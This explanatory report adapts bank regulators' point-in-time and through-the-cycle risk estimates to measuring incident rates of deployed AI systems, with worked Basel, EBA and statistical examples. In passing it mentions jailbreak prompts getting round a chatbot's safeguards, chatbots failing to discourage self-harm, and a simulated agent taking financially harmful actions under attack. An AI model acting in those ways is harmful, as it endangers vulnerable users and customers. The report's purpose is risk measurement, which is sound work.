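# Through-the-cycle and point-in-time estimates of the risk of deployed AI

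## What do the two kinds of estimate measure?

Point-in-time and through-the-cycle estimates are two ways to quantify a risk that varies with outside conditions. The terms come from banking, where lenders estimate how many of their borrowers will stop paying. A point-in-time estimate reflects conditions in the period just measured. A through-the-cycle estimate gives the average risk over a representative mix of calm and stressed periods. The same choice arises with deployed AI systems. A company that counts its chatbot's failures during three quiet months gets a point-in-time estimate, which may be a poor guide to the failure rate during an election, a natural disaster or a determined attack.

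Suppose a bank grades its business borrowers by creditworthiness, and the annual default rate in one grade is 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 3.6 and 0.8 per cent over five years. An analyst who averages the first three years gets 0.53 per cent, while one who averages all five gets 1.2 per cent. Both averages are correct, but only the second includes the recession in year four. If the grade has 10,000 borrowers, the bank would plan for 53 defaults a year using the first average and 120 using the second, and 360 borrowers default in the recession year.

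A borrower defaults when it fails to meet its obligations, and banks commonly treat a payment more than 90 days overdue as a default. The default rate is the number of defaults in a group divided by the number of borrowers in it. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026), guidelines from the body that writes international standards for banks, points out that the default rate is measured after the event and describes a group. The probability of default (PD) is the forecast chance that a borrower will default within one year. The 0.5 per cent for year three is therefore a default rate, while "0.53 per cent next year" is a PD, which holds only if next year resembles the three before it.

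The Central Bank of the UAE's *Key Definitions and Interpretations* defines both terms broadly enough to fit almost any metric. A point-in-time assessment is the metric's value given current economic conditions, and a through-the-cycle assessment is its value across one or several economic cycles. Statisticians would call the first a conditional probability and the second an unconditional one.

A good point-in-time estimate also looks ahead. *Endogenous Derivation and Forecast of Lifetime PDs* (2015) describes it as the default rate to expect in the nearest future, given everything known about the borrower and the economy, and defines the through-the-cycle PD as the unconditional expectation. By that standard 0.53 per cent is a crude point-in-time estimate, since an analyst who saw order books collapsing at the end of year three should have raised it. A crude estimate can also be too high.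 An analyst who forecast year five from year four alone would have predicted 3.6 per cent, when the actual rate was 0.8 per cent.

### Present risk, average risk and risk under stress

The example contains a third quantity, the 3.6 per cent of the recession year, and people often confuse it with the average. The model behind the international capital rules, which Oldrich Vasicek introduced, shows how the three fit together. Dömötör and Illés (2025), in *Through-the-Cycle PD Estimation Under Incomplete Data*, set it out as follows. Each borrower's condition is

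$$X = \sqrt{\rho}\,F + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z$$

where F is a common factor, in effect the state of the economy, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution, and ρ measures how strongly the borrowers' fortunes move together. A borrower defaults when X falls below a threshold. If p is the PD averaged over all states of the economy, then the PD in one particular state f is

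$$p(f) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{\rho}\,f}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

At the example's average default rate of 1.2 per cent, the Basel formula for corporate loans gives a ρ of about 0.186. The default rate is then 0.62 per cent in a middling year (f = 0), 3.7 per cent in a bad one (f = −1.5), and about 15 per cent in the one-in-a-thousand year that the capital rules are designed for. The middling year's rate is only about half the average because bad years raise the rate much more than good years lower it. An analyst with data from only ordinary years can therefore arrive at an estimate well below the average.

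The terminology has not always distinguished average risk from stressed risk. The Basel Committee's *Range of Practice in Banks' Internal Ratings Systems* (2000) described a through-the-cycle process as one that assesses the borrower in a worst-case scenario, at the bottom of the cycle. Saudi Arabia's central bank, SAMA, used nearly the same wording in a rule that no longer applies, *Through-the-Cycle Rating System* (2006). Erik Heitfield of the US Federal Reserve, writing in the Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), warned that the terms often mean different things to different people. He separated an "unstressed" PD, which uses all current information, from a "stressed" PD, which assumes adverse conditions. Dömötör and Illés use "through-the-cycle" for the average and a separate name for the worst case. This report does the same, so in the example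 the through-the-cycle estimate is 1.2 per cent and the stressed rate is 3.6 per cent. A regulator who asked only for "the through-the-cycle figure" could get either number.

The two terms also describe ways of grading borrowers, which can cause confusion. Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, explains the effect in *Probability of default in IRB approaches* (2021). Under point-in-time grading, a downturn moves borrowers into worse grades, so the default rate within each grade stays fairly steady. Under through-the-cycle grading, borrowers stay in their grades and the default rate within each grade rises and falls. If a grade's default rate jumps from 0.5 to 3.6 per cent, the bank has not regraded its borrowers. Deployed AI systems usually aren't regraded either. If nobody moves a chatbot into a riskier class when an election campaign opens, any change in its risk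 has to show up in its own failure rate.

### From defaults to incidents

An incident, the counterpart of a default, is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or fails in a way defined before the measurement. Defining this in advance matters because there is no settled definition. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) calls existing definitions of AI incidents inconsistent and unclear. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the analyst specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what time.

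Mengesha and colleagues use chatbots and self-harm as their worked case. An incident is a conversation in which a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them. Exposure is the number of opportunities for an incident, here the conversations in which US users seek support about such thoughts. For other systems, it might be the miles a driverless car drives or the tasks an AI agent attempts. The incident rate is incidents divided by exposure over a stated period. If a chatbot failed in 40 of 200,000 such conversations, its rate would be 2 per 10,000. In practice, exposure is the hard part to measure because companies publish little about usage. The evaluation window is the period over which someone observes the system to estimate its risk, and the paper compares the calendar years 2024 and 2025.

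A stress regime is a period in which outside conditions or attackers raise the incident rate, the severity of incidents, or both. For this chatbot, it might be the two weeks after someone posts a prompt that gets round its safeguards. An increase in users alone is not a stress regime. If twice as many distressed people write to the chatbot and it fails in the same share of conversations, the number of incidents doubles but the rate stays at 2 per 10,000. The extra incidents can still be a serious problem for whoever has to respond to them.

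Two risk estimates can be compared only if they use the same unit. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the same harm can look improbable per interaction and probable per year. If the chance of harm is one in a million per conversation, ten million independent conversations in a year produce ten expected incidents, and a year with none is very unlikely. Stating the risk as a rate per unit of exposure avoids this ambiguity.

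| Credit term | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Grade of borrowers | Deployed AI system |
| One borrower observed for one year | One unit of exposure: a conversation, a mile, a task |
| Default | Incident |
| Default rate | Incident rate |
| Probability of default | Forecast incident rate for a coming period |
| Years of default data | Evaluation window |
| Recession | Stress regime |
| Point-in-time PD | Incident rate expected under the conditions just measured |
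| Through-the-cycle PD | Average incident rate over calm and stressed periods |
| Stressed PD | Stressed rate: the incident rate while a stress regime is under way |

No published work appears to apply the point-in-time and through-the-cycle distinction to AI incident rates, so its use here is an analogy. Mehta (2026) comes close in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which compares the governance of frontier AI with bank regulation before 2008 and borrows from the reforms that followed. Banerjee and Raju (2026) also come close in *CENTRY*, which treats AI risk as a quantity that changes over a system's life, but they use "point-in-time" to mean a one-off check as opposed to continuous monitoring. Their distinction differs from the one used here, because even continuous monitoring through two calm years yields a calm-period estimate.

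The closest related work is *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by two Federal Reserve researchers (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026). It adapts the bankers' formula for expected loss, which multiplies the probability of default (PD) by the share of the loan lost and the amount outstanding. For an AI agent, these three terms become the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can reach. If each step of a task has a chance h of harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T.

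Nagaraj and Lee simulate a customer-service agent that takes 12 consequential steps per session. The chance of a financially harmful action is 0.004 per step in ordinary sessions and 0.18 in the 3 per cent of sessions under attack. The formula implies that at least one such action occurs in 4.7 per cent of ordinary sessions and 91 per cent of attacked ones, an average of about 7.3 per cent across all sessions. They chose the parameters for illustration, so the results don't establish the size of the risk for real agents, but the example includes all three quantities. An evaluation over a period without attacks would give an estimate of 4.7 per cent. It would also miss that, in the simulation, an attack cuts the recoverable share of the harm from 85 to 25 per cent.

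Nagaraj and Lee call the match between PD and its AI counterpart only partial, and their reasons also apply to this analogy. Harmful actions are rare, so there is little data. A more serious problem is that attackers study an AI system's defences, which has no equivalent in a recession, and next year's attacks may be worse than last year's. AI systems also may not face a cycle in which good and bad periods return in recognisable form. A bank can at least look back over past recessions, but a through-the-cycle estimate for AI has to rest on a judgement about what mix of conditions is representative.

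Some published AI figures already have the form of a point-in-time estimate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a language model's measured failure probability by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. The paper states that this assumes independent queries and fixed operating conditions. AIUC, an insurer of AI systems, divides an index of incidents by an index of usage and finds that the ratio fell by over 80 per cent from 2023 to 2025. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) takes this as a sign that frontier systems are becoming more reliable per unit of usage. That may well be right, but changes in what people report would also move the ratio. A ratio for a whole year also doesn't separate calm weeks from bad ones.

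### Which decisions need which estimate

Banks keep both kinds of estimate because they use them for different things. Heitfield observed that banks tend to use point-in-time ratings to set prices or track the current risk of their loans, and through-the-cycle ratings to decide whether to lend. The Open Risk Manual, a reference wiki, divides the uses similarly in *Point-in-time versus Through-the-cycle* and adds regulatory capital to the through-the-cycle uses, where the Basel rules call for long-run probabilities of default.

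The division carries over to AI fairly well. A company deciding how many human reviewers to put on tonight's shift, or whether to switch off a feature for the weekend, needs an estimate of present risk, because a long-run average would badly understate the risk during an attack. Whoever permits a system to be deployed to millions of people needs the long-run average, to estimate the harm over the life of the deployment, and also the stressed rate. The permission will outlast the conditions of the evaluation window.

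The average alone is not enough, because two systems with the same average can need different precautions. For example, one system might cause 1.2 incidents per 10,000 conversations in every period, while another causes 0.6 in four periods out of five and 3.6 in the fifth. If use is equal in each period, both average 1.2. But limiting use in the fifth period could prevent up to 60% of the second system's incidents and only up to 20% of the first's. A response team sized for the average would also have only a third of the capacity it needed for the second system in that period.

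## How do bank rules stop good years from setting the estimate?

Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank with its supervisor's approval sorts its borrowers into grades, estimates a PD for each grade, and uses those PDs to work out how much capital it needs. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. A lower PD reduces the capital required, and capital is expensive, so a bank gains if it bases its estimates on good years. The rules that limit this are in *IRB approach*, chapter CRE36 of the Basel Committee's international rulebook, whose current version took effect in January 2023.

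### Which years go into the average

Paragraph 36.63 requires the PD for a grade to be a long-run average of the one-year default rates of its borrowers. Under paragraph 36.79, a bank must have at least five years of data from at least one source, and must use a longer run if it has one that is relevant. The Committee adds that the data "should include a representative mix of good and bad years". This mix removes the bias, but the Committee's "should" is weaker than the "must" it applies to the five-year minimum. The American economy grew from mid-2009 to early 2020, so a bank whose records started in 2010 could have met the minimum with only good years.

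That bank would still have to show that its data represent long-run experience (paragraph 36.64) and that the economic conditions behind the data are relevant to current and foreseeable ones (36.66). These requirements can conflict, because the data most likely to include a recession are the oldest, from a time when the bank may have lent to different people on different terms.

Paragraph 36.67 requires a bank to add a margin of conservatism to its estimate to cover the error that remains, and the margin must be larger where data and methods are poorer. For example, a bank might report 1.5 per cent if its best estimate is 1.2 per cent and it thinks the true average could plausibly be 0.3 percentage points higher. The Committee gives no formula for the margin. The margin can only raise the estimate, because its purpose is to prevent over-optimism.

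A recession also makes each default more expensive, since the bank may have to sell the borrower's property in a falling market. Paragraph 36.83 covers this through the loss given default (LGD), the share of a loan that the bank loses when the borrower defaults. The LGD must reflect downturn conditions if losses per default rise in a downturn, and it can't be lower than the long-run average in which every default has equal weight. In the earlier example of a grade with 10,000 borrowers, 360 of the 600 defaults over five years came in the recession. If the bank lost 50 per cent on those loans and 30 per cent on the other 240, the average over all defaults is 42 per cent, whereas an average of the five yearly figures would be only 34 per cent. The 42 per cent is only a minimum, and a bank that expects to lose 50 per cent in a downturn needs an LGD of about 50 per cent. For loans to companies,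 the data must cover at least seven years, and ideally a complete economic cycle.

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains why the Committee wants an average PD but a downturn LGD. The capital formula already converts an average PD into a stressed one. The Committee considered a similar conversion for LGD but decided that banks' methods were still changing too much for a single formula, so it left the banks to estimate the downturn figure themselves.

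### How the formula adds the stress

The Committee wants a bank to have enough capital for all but the worst year in a thousand. The formula for the default rate in that year is

$$\text{stressed PD} = N\left[\frac{G(PD) + \sqrt{R}\;G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right]$$

This is the Vasicek formula from the previous section in the Committee's notation, with N in place of Φ and R in place of ρ. PD is the bank's average default rate for the grade. G is the inverse of N, so G(PD) is the threshold below which a borrower defaults. G(0.999) is 3.09, which puts the state of the economy, f, at −3.09. Only one year in a thousand is worse.

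For large companies, the Committee sets R between 0.12 and 0.24, with lower values for riskier borrowers. For example, a large company in a grade with an average PD of 1 per cent has an R of 0.193. The threshold G(0.01) is −2.326. The bad economy adds √0.193 × 3.090, or 1.358, which brings the numerator to −0.969. Dividing by √0.807, or 0.898, gives −1.078. N(−1.078) is 0.14, so about 14 per cent of such companies would default in the one-in-a-thousand year.

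Now suppose that the bank has data from calm years only and puts the PD at 0.5 per cent. R rises to 0.213 and the formula gives about 9.8 per cent. Halving the PD has cut the stressed rate by 30 per cent. (With R still at 0.193, the result would have been just under 9 per cent, so the sliding scale for R makes up a little of the shortfall.)

The required capital is the LGD multiplied by the difference between the stressed PD and the average PD. The formula subtracts the average PD because the Committee expects banks to cover average losses out of provisions and income. With an LGD of 40 per cent, and before an adjustment for the length of the loan, a bank needs about €52 million of capital for €1 billion of lending at a PD of 1 per cent, and €37 million at 0.5 per cent. If leaving out the bad years lowered its PD estimate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the bank would need about €15 million less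 capital.

So the formula does not protect against a sample of calm years, because it stresses whatever average the bank puts in. The Explanatory Note makes this harder to see by describing the average PD as reflecting default rates "under normal business conditions". Read literally, that means the rate in a middling year, which was only about half of the average in the earlier example. The formula requires an average over all states of the economy, and the "representative mix" in CRE36 is much closer to that.

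The model also assumes many small loans and a single common factor, so the borrowers' individual luck cancels out. The Committee chose it because the capital for a loan then depends only on that loan, whatever else the bank holds. As a result, a bank with most of its loans in one industry carries more risk than the formula calculates, and its supervisor has to deal with the difference separately.

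### When the bad years are missing

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed rules for banks, turned the "representative mix" into a procedure in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017, from paragraph 82).

A bank starts with the latest five years and adds older ones where it needs them to capture the likely range of default rates. To judge whether the period is representative, it then looks at how much the yearly default rates varied and how many bad years, if any, show up in relevant economic indicators. It also considers whether the economy, the law or the business environment has changed significantly.

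If the period passes, the estimate is the plain average of the yearly rates. The EBA lets a bank give recent years more weight only for retail loans, and only if those years predict losses better. Weighting years equally matters when lending shrinks in a downturn. Suppose the grade in the example had 10,000 borrowers in each ordinary year but only 5,000 in the recession year. The average of the yearly rates is still 1.2 per cent. Dividing all defaults by all borrowers would give 0.93 per cent, because the recession would count for half as much as any other year.

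If the period has too few bad years, or none, the bank should adjust the average. If it has too many, the bank may adjust the average, but only where the economic indicators correlate significantly with the default rates. ("Should" means an obligation here, because the guidelines explain how to comply with a binding EU regulation.) The difference makes sense given the bank's incentives. An estimate that is too low leaves the bank short of capital in a recession, when it is hardest to raise more. An estimate that is too high costs shareholders money, so the bank already has a reason to correct it.

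If a bank adjusts its final figure below the average of all its observed default rates, it must also compare that figure with the average of the latest five years or of all available years, whichever is higher, and justify the gap. For example, a bank with yearly default rates of 0.6, 3.6, 0.5, 3.6 and 0.8 per cent has an average of 1.82 per cent. It might reasonably argue that two recessions in five years are unusual and that 1.2 per cent is nearer the truth, but it would have to prove its case.

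The paragraphs on adjustment prescribe no method for filling in a missing recession. Suppose a bank has five calm years with an average default rate of 0.6 per cent and learns from other lenders that similar borrowers default at a rate of 3.6 per cent in a recession. Its estimate is 1.2 per cent if it assumes one recession year in five, and 0.9 per cent if it assumes one in ten. The bank can't tell from its own data which assumption is right.

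The bank first corrects the bias it knows about, then adds a margin of conservatism for what it is unsure of, including the correction itself. The margin cannot replace the correction. The EBA's *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026) describes three sources of the margin: flawed data or methods, changes in the bank's processes or the outside world, and ordinary statistical error. In the example, the difference between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent is a correction, and the margin covers doubt about whether recessions come every five years or every ten.

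The 2026 paper opened a review of these rules but does not propose dropping the long-run average. The EBA is considering simpler ways to set the margin and a clearer test of whether data are representative. It is also looking at banks that calibrate PDs on samples shorter than the history behind their long-run averages. For downturn LGDs, it may give more weight to a simple benchmark, the average loss rate of the two worst years. These ideas are preliminary, and the EBA lists the 2017 guidelines as still in force.

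### Sorting borrowers is a separate choice

Under the Basel rules in CRE36, a bank first sorts borrowers into grades and then, as a separate step, estimates a probability of default (PD) for each grade. The requirement to use a long-run average applies to the second step. People often say that Basel requires through-the-cycle ratings, but this confuses the two steps.

The Basel Committee gives banks some freedom in their rating philosophy, which is how far a borrower's grade follows the economy. Paragraphs 36.29 and 36.30 tell banks to look more than one year ahead and to rate a borrower on its ability to pay despite adverse conditions, which leans towards through-the-cycle grading. But the Committee also says that changes in the borrower or its industry should move it between grades, and that business-cycle effects "may also be a driver". A bank can therefore let its grades follow the economy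 to some extent. For highly leveraged borrowers such as hedge funds, the Committee requires default probabilities based on periods of stressed volatility.

The choice has a large effect on capital. Suppose two banks have the same 10,000 borrowers, of whom 0.6 per cent default in a calm year and 3.6 per cent in a recession. The first bank moves borrowers between two grades as conditions change. Every year, 0.5 per cent of the borrowers in grade A default, and 4 per cent of those in grade B. The second bank keeps everyone in one grade, with a long-run average PD of 1.2 per cent. The capital figures below use the formula above, with an LGD of 40 per cent and no adjustment for the length of the loans.

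| | Calm year | Recession year |
|---|---|---|
| First bank: borrowers in grade A | 9,700 | 1,100 |
| First bank: borrowers in grade B | 300 | 8,900 |
| First bank: average PD across all borrowers | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| First bank: capital per €100 lent | €3.90 | €8.10 |
| Second bank: average PD across all borrowers | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Second bank: capital per €100 lent | €5.60 | €5.60 |

Both banks use a long-run average for every grade, as paragraph 36.63 requires. Yet the first bank's overall estimate is point-in-time, and in a calm year it is half the second bank's. A rule about averages within grades can't stop good years from setting the total if borrowers can move between grades. The EBA addresses this only lightly, by letting banks calibrate PDs either grade by grade or across a whole segment of borrowers and asking them to assess how their choice affects the way PDs change over time.

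### Portfolios with few defaults

Some borrowers, such as governments and large banks, default so rarely that an average of past default rates is of little use for estimating their risk. The Basel Committee notes in its guidelines that a portfolio may also have had no recent losses even though longer experience suggests that losses are likely. In that case, the bank should consider what causes losses as well as its recent record.

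The Committee suggests several ways to estimate default risk when data are scarce. Banks can pool their records or merge neighbouring grades. They can count defaults over several years and convert the result to an annual rate, so that a 2 per cent chance of default over five years becomes about 0.4 per cent a year. Where outside support has kept borrowers from defaulting, a bank can also count a fall to the lowest grade short of default as a default, though it must then calibrate the result to actual defaults.

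Where the estimate is still too unreliable, the bank can use its upper bound. Suppose that none of 500 borrowers defaults in a year. The observed rate is zero, but if the true PD were 0.6 per cent and the borrowers independent, a year without defaults would still happen about one time in twenty. The bank could therefore report 0.6 per cent as a 95 per cent upper bound. This allows for luck among the borrowers but not for a good year, so if the economy was strong, the bound applies to the default rate in a strong economy. To bound the long-run average, the bank must also account for the common factor, which makes the bound higher.

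### Market risk and accounting

Market-risk rules, which cover losses on bonds, shares and other traded assets, address the problem more directly. Before the 2008 crisis, banks typically estimated possible trading losses from a recent stretch of prices. After several quiet years the estimates were low, and losses in 2007 and 2008 far exceeded them. In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second calculation based on a past period of stress. Its later market-risk standard bases the main measure on stressed conditions for banks that use their own models.

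Under that standard, a bank searches its data back to at least 2007 for the twelve months that would have been worst for its present holdings. It then estimates its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent of outcomes, as if those conditions had returned. Many of today's assets have no price history going back that far, so the bank may run the stressed calculation on a reduced set of market prices and scale up the result. The scaling factor is today's loss on the full set divided by today's loss on the reduced set, and it can't be less than one. If the reduced set gives a loss of €30 million under stress and €10 million today, and the full set gives €12 million today, the stressed estimate is 30 × 12/10, or €36 million.

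This method needs no judgement about how often bad years come. The bank only has to find one and ask what its current portfolio would lose in it. The result is a stressed figure and no guide to the average. It also depends on a past crisis that resembles the next one. The EU is revising its version of these rules: Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reported that the Commission wanted to keep a level playing field with the United States. (FRTB is the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, the project that produced the standard.)

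By contrast, IFRS 9, the international standard for how companies account for loans, requires a point-in-time estimate. A bank must set aside money for the losses it expects. For a loan in good condition, the estimate covers losses from defaults in the next twelve months. For a loan whose risk has risen significantly, it covers losses over the loan's remaining life. The estimate must reflect past events, current conditions and forecasts. It must also be unbiased and weighted by probability, so the bank can't add a margin of conservatism.

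Suppose the default rate for a grade is 0.6 per cent in a calm year and 3.6 per cent in a recession. If forecasters put the chance of a recession next year at 5 per cent, the probability of default (PD) used for accounting is 0.75 per cent. If they raise that chance to 60 per cent, the accounting PD rises to 2.4 per cent. The long-run PD used for capital is 1.2 per cent in both cases. Accountants use the current figure because accounts are meant to show investors what the loans are worth on a given date. A provision held at the long-run average would overstate expected losses in a boom and understate them at the start of a slump. The Basel Committee accepts that the two sets of estimates will differ, as long as the bank can explain how they are related.

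### Criticisms of the rules

Critics have long complained that risk-based capital is procyclical, meaning it amplifies booms and slumps. The first bank in the table needs €3.90 of capital per €100 lent in a calm year and €8.10 in a recession. It can lend freely in good times, but must then find more capital or cut its lending when losing credit hurts its customers most. Defenders of the rules reply that long-run averages and steadier grades dampen the swing, as the second bank's figures show. Basel III, the package of reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, also lets national authorities demand extra capital during credit booms. Both help, but the dampening depends on a choice of grading method that the Committee leaves largely to banks, and the extra capital depends on an authority being willing to act during a boom.

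Averaging over many years makes estimates steadier, but it can hide deterioration. Suppose a bank relaxes its lending standards and the true long-run PD of a grade rises from 1.2 to 2 per cent. After a year at the new rate, a ten-year average has risen only to 1.28 per cent. The Committee therefore treats an average as valid only for comparable lending. Banks must take changes in lending practice into account, review their estimates at least yearly and rate a borrower again when important news about it arrives. A bank that follows these rules should not wait ten years for the average to catch up, but it has to notice that its standards have slipped with little help from the average.

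Another weakness is that neither CRE36 nor the EBA's procedure sets a threshold, in default rates or lost output, for what counts as a "bad year". Regulators can fairly reply that a single threshold would be wrong for most portfolios, because a bad year for shipping companies may be a good one for supermarkets. They have been more specific about LGDs. The Basel Committee gives shrinking output and high unemployment as examples of downturn conditions for a diversified portfolio of business loans, and the EU has a technical standard on the nature, severity and duration of a downturn. For PDs, the bank makes the judgement and its supervisor reviews it. Two honest banks can reach quite different answers, as the choice between one recession in five years and one in ten showed.

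The most damaging criticism is that banks' own models produced capital requirements that were too low, or at least too varied to trust. In its 2017 guidelines, the EBA reported large differences between banks that their risks did not explain, and partly blamed excessive flexibility in the rules. This is good evidence of inconsistency but weaker evidence that estimates were generally too low, since models that disagree could be wrong in either direction.

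The Basel Committee responded in 2017 with the output floor. Regulators base capital requirements on risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Under the floor, a bank's total can't fall below 72.5 per cent of the total under the standardised approach, which uses fixed weights. If a bank's models produce €60 billion and the standardised approach produces €100 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, estimated that the floor would add €500 billion to EU banks' risk-weighted assets and raise risk charges by an average of 8 per cent by 2033, when it applies in full.

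It is uncertain whether Europe will get that far. The United States has rejected the floor, which leaves the EU with difficult decisions (Wilkes, 2026, *Europe's next chore*). France's bank supervisor wants permanent changes, but Finnish and Dutch supervisors are resisting the push for relief (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*). According to Walker (2026, *Rewriting the output floor*), making the EU's temporary reliefs permanent would cut requirements the most by 2033 of the options under discussion.

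An output floor based on fixed weights guards against estimates that are too low because they rest on good years, since the weights don't fall when a bank's recent default rates do. Part of the case for relaxing the floor is that variability between banks' models has already been dealt with. Alexander (2026), in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, reported a senior French supervisor's argument that a European review of internal models and repairs to credit-risk models have done this. If so, one reason for the floor has weakened, but banks that all calibrate to the same decade of low defaults can still produce estimates that agree closely and are all too low.

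The floor is a crude protection because it has no effect on a bank whose modelled total is already above it, even if that total was estimated from calm years. It can also raise the requirement for a bank whose low estimate is correct, and the EBA warns that rules too insensitive to risk can encourage banks to take on riskier assets.

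## How far can a calm period understate risk?

Two numbers determine how far a calm-period estimate falls short of the long-run average: the share of time that a system spends under stress, s, and the ratio of its stressed rate to its calm rate, m. If the calm rate is r and people use the system equally in both kinds of period, the average rate is

$$\bar{r} = (1-s)\,r + s\,m\,r = r\,[1 + s(m-1)]$$

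The term in square brackets is the average rate divided by the calm rate. If a chatbot causes 2 incidents per million uses in calm periods and 40 under stress, and is under stress 5 per cent of the time (about 18 days a year), then m is 20 and the average is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 40, or 3.9 per million. A company that measured only calm weeks would expect about half the incidents it gets over the long run. Slightly more than half of all incidents would occur in those 18 days.

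Use may also rise under stress, for example because worried people turn to a chatbot for news. If it rises by a factor u, the stressed days carry more weight:

$$\bar{r}_u = r\,\frac{(1-s) + s\,u\,m}{(1-s) + s\,u}$$

If use doubles in bad times, the average is (1.9 + 4.0) / (0.95 + 0.10), or 5.6 per million. Only the 5.6 gives the right total when multiplied by the year's uses, because it is an average over uses, while the 3.9 is an average over days. Banks weight years equally so that a recession doesn't count for less when lending falls. A chatbot may be used more in bad times, and equal weighting would then give those times too little weight.

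The factor 1 + s(m − 1) varies a great deal with its two inputs:

| Share of time under stress | Stressed rate 2 times the calm rate | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.19 | 1.99 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.95 | 5.95 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 4.80 | 20.80 |

Stress that doubles the rate barely raises the average unless it is common, but a hundredfold rise doubles the average even if it lasts less than four days a year. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulated customer-service agent, 3 per cent of sessions were under attack and the stressed rate was about 19 times the ordinary one, so the average rate was 1.55 times the ordinary rate.

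A calm-period estimate understates the stressed rate by much more than it understates the average. In the chatbot example, it is too low by a factor of 2 for the average and by a factor of 20 for the bad days. The factor of 20 doesn't shrink when stress becomes rarer.

### How often a window contains no stress

If episodes of stress begin at random, λ times a year on average, the chance that none begins within t years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. At two episodes a year, that chance is 85 per cent for a 30-day window, 61 per cent for 90 days and 13.5 per cent for a full year. The window must be about 18 months long to have a 95 per cent chance of including the start of at least one episode.

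Some windows open during an episode. In the chatbot example, where each of the two yearly episodes lasts about nine days, allowing for this overlap lowers the chance of a window with no stress to 81 per cent for 30 days and 58 per cent for 90. Bunching makes calm windows more likely. If the two episodes always came together, perhaps because one successful attack prompts another, the chance that none begins in 90 days would rise from 61 to 78 per cent, and the 18 months would become three years.

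Observing one episode in 18 months also gives little information about how common episodes are, so s remains almost unknown. At the usual 95 per cent level, that count is compatible with anything from one episode in about sixty years to nearly four a year.

A randomly chosen window gives an unbiased estimate. About four in five 30-day windows would give the chatbot a rate of 2 per million, roughly half the true rate. A window containing a whole nine-day episode would give about 13, more than three times the true rate, and the average over all possible windows is still 3.9. Bias arises when something removes the high estimates. An analyst can drop a bad week as an outlier, or a developer can schedule an evaluation for a quiet month. Elections make such scheduling easier because their dates are known in advance.

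### Why more calm data cannot bound the stressed rate

A company that has seen no incidents can still put an upper limit on the rate, as a bank can for a group of borrowers without defaults. If the true rate is q and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without an incident is $(1-q)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

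The approximation 3/n is called the "rule of three", and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the exact formula to software that flags AI-written text. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000, an auditor needs 2,995 human-written documents with no false alarms. The auditor must also fix the number of documents beforehand, so a company that restarts its count after every incident until it gets a clean run can't use 3/n.

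Drug regulators require this rule for side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the upper bound on the risk of stroke is 0.1 per cent. If only 60 of them were over eighty, the bound for that group is about 5 per cent, and recruiting more forty-year-olds won't lower it.

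Calm and stressed uses are subgroups in the same sense. Three million calm conversations without an incident give an upper bound of 1 incident per million for calm conversations. The data include no stressed conversations, so they can't rule out a failure in every one. Another 30 million incident-free calm conversations would lower the calm bound to about 0.1 per million but leave the stressed bound at 100 per cent. It is implausible that a chatbot would fail in every stressed conversation, but the evidence against this has to come from outside the calm data. To show that the stressed rate is below 40 per million, the company would need about 75,000 stressed conversations without an incident.

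Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what happens when the mix of conditions in testing differs from the mix in operation. Their main application is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, which must respond to several classes of emergency. Let class i make up a share $p_i$ of real emergencies, and let the software have passed $n_i$ tests of that class without failure. With confidence 1 − α, the overall failure probability is no higher than

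$$\max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The class with the fewest tests for its share of real emergencies therefore sets the bound. In their numerical example the software passes 3,000 tests in five classes, of which only six tests, or 0.2 per cent, belong to the rarest class. If that class is equally rare in operation, the 95 per cent bound is 1 in 1,000, as the rule of three predicts. If its share rises to 10.2 per cent, the exact bound becomes 4 per cent, which is 40 times higher. Six clean tests can't exclude a failure probability of 39 per cent in that class, and 10.2 per cent of 39 per cent is 4 per cent. (The formula above is deliberately cautious and gives 5.1 per cent.)

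Testers can fix this with few extra tests if they can produce the rare conditions on demand. Bishop and Povyakalo lower the bound to 0.22 per cent by adding 300 tests of the rarest class, which increases the number of tests by a tenth. A reactor's emergencies are easier to list and simulate than the situations a chatbot may encounter, so an AI developer may not know which class needs more tests.

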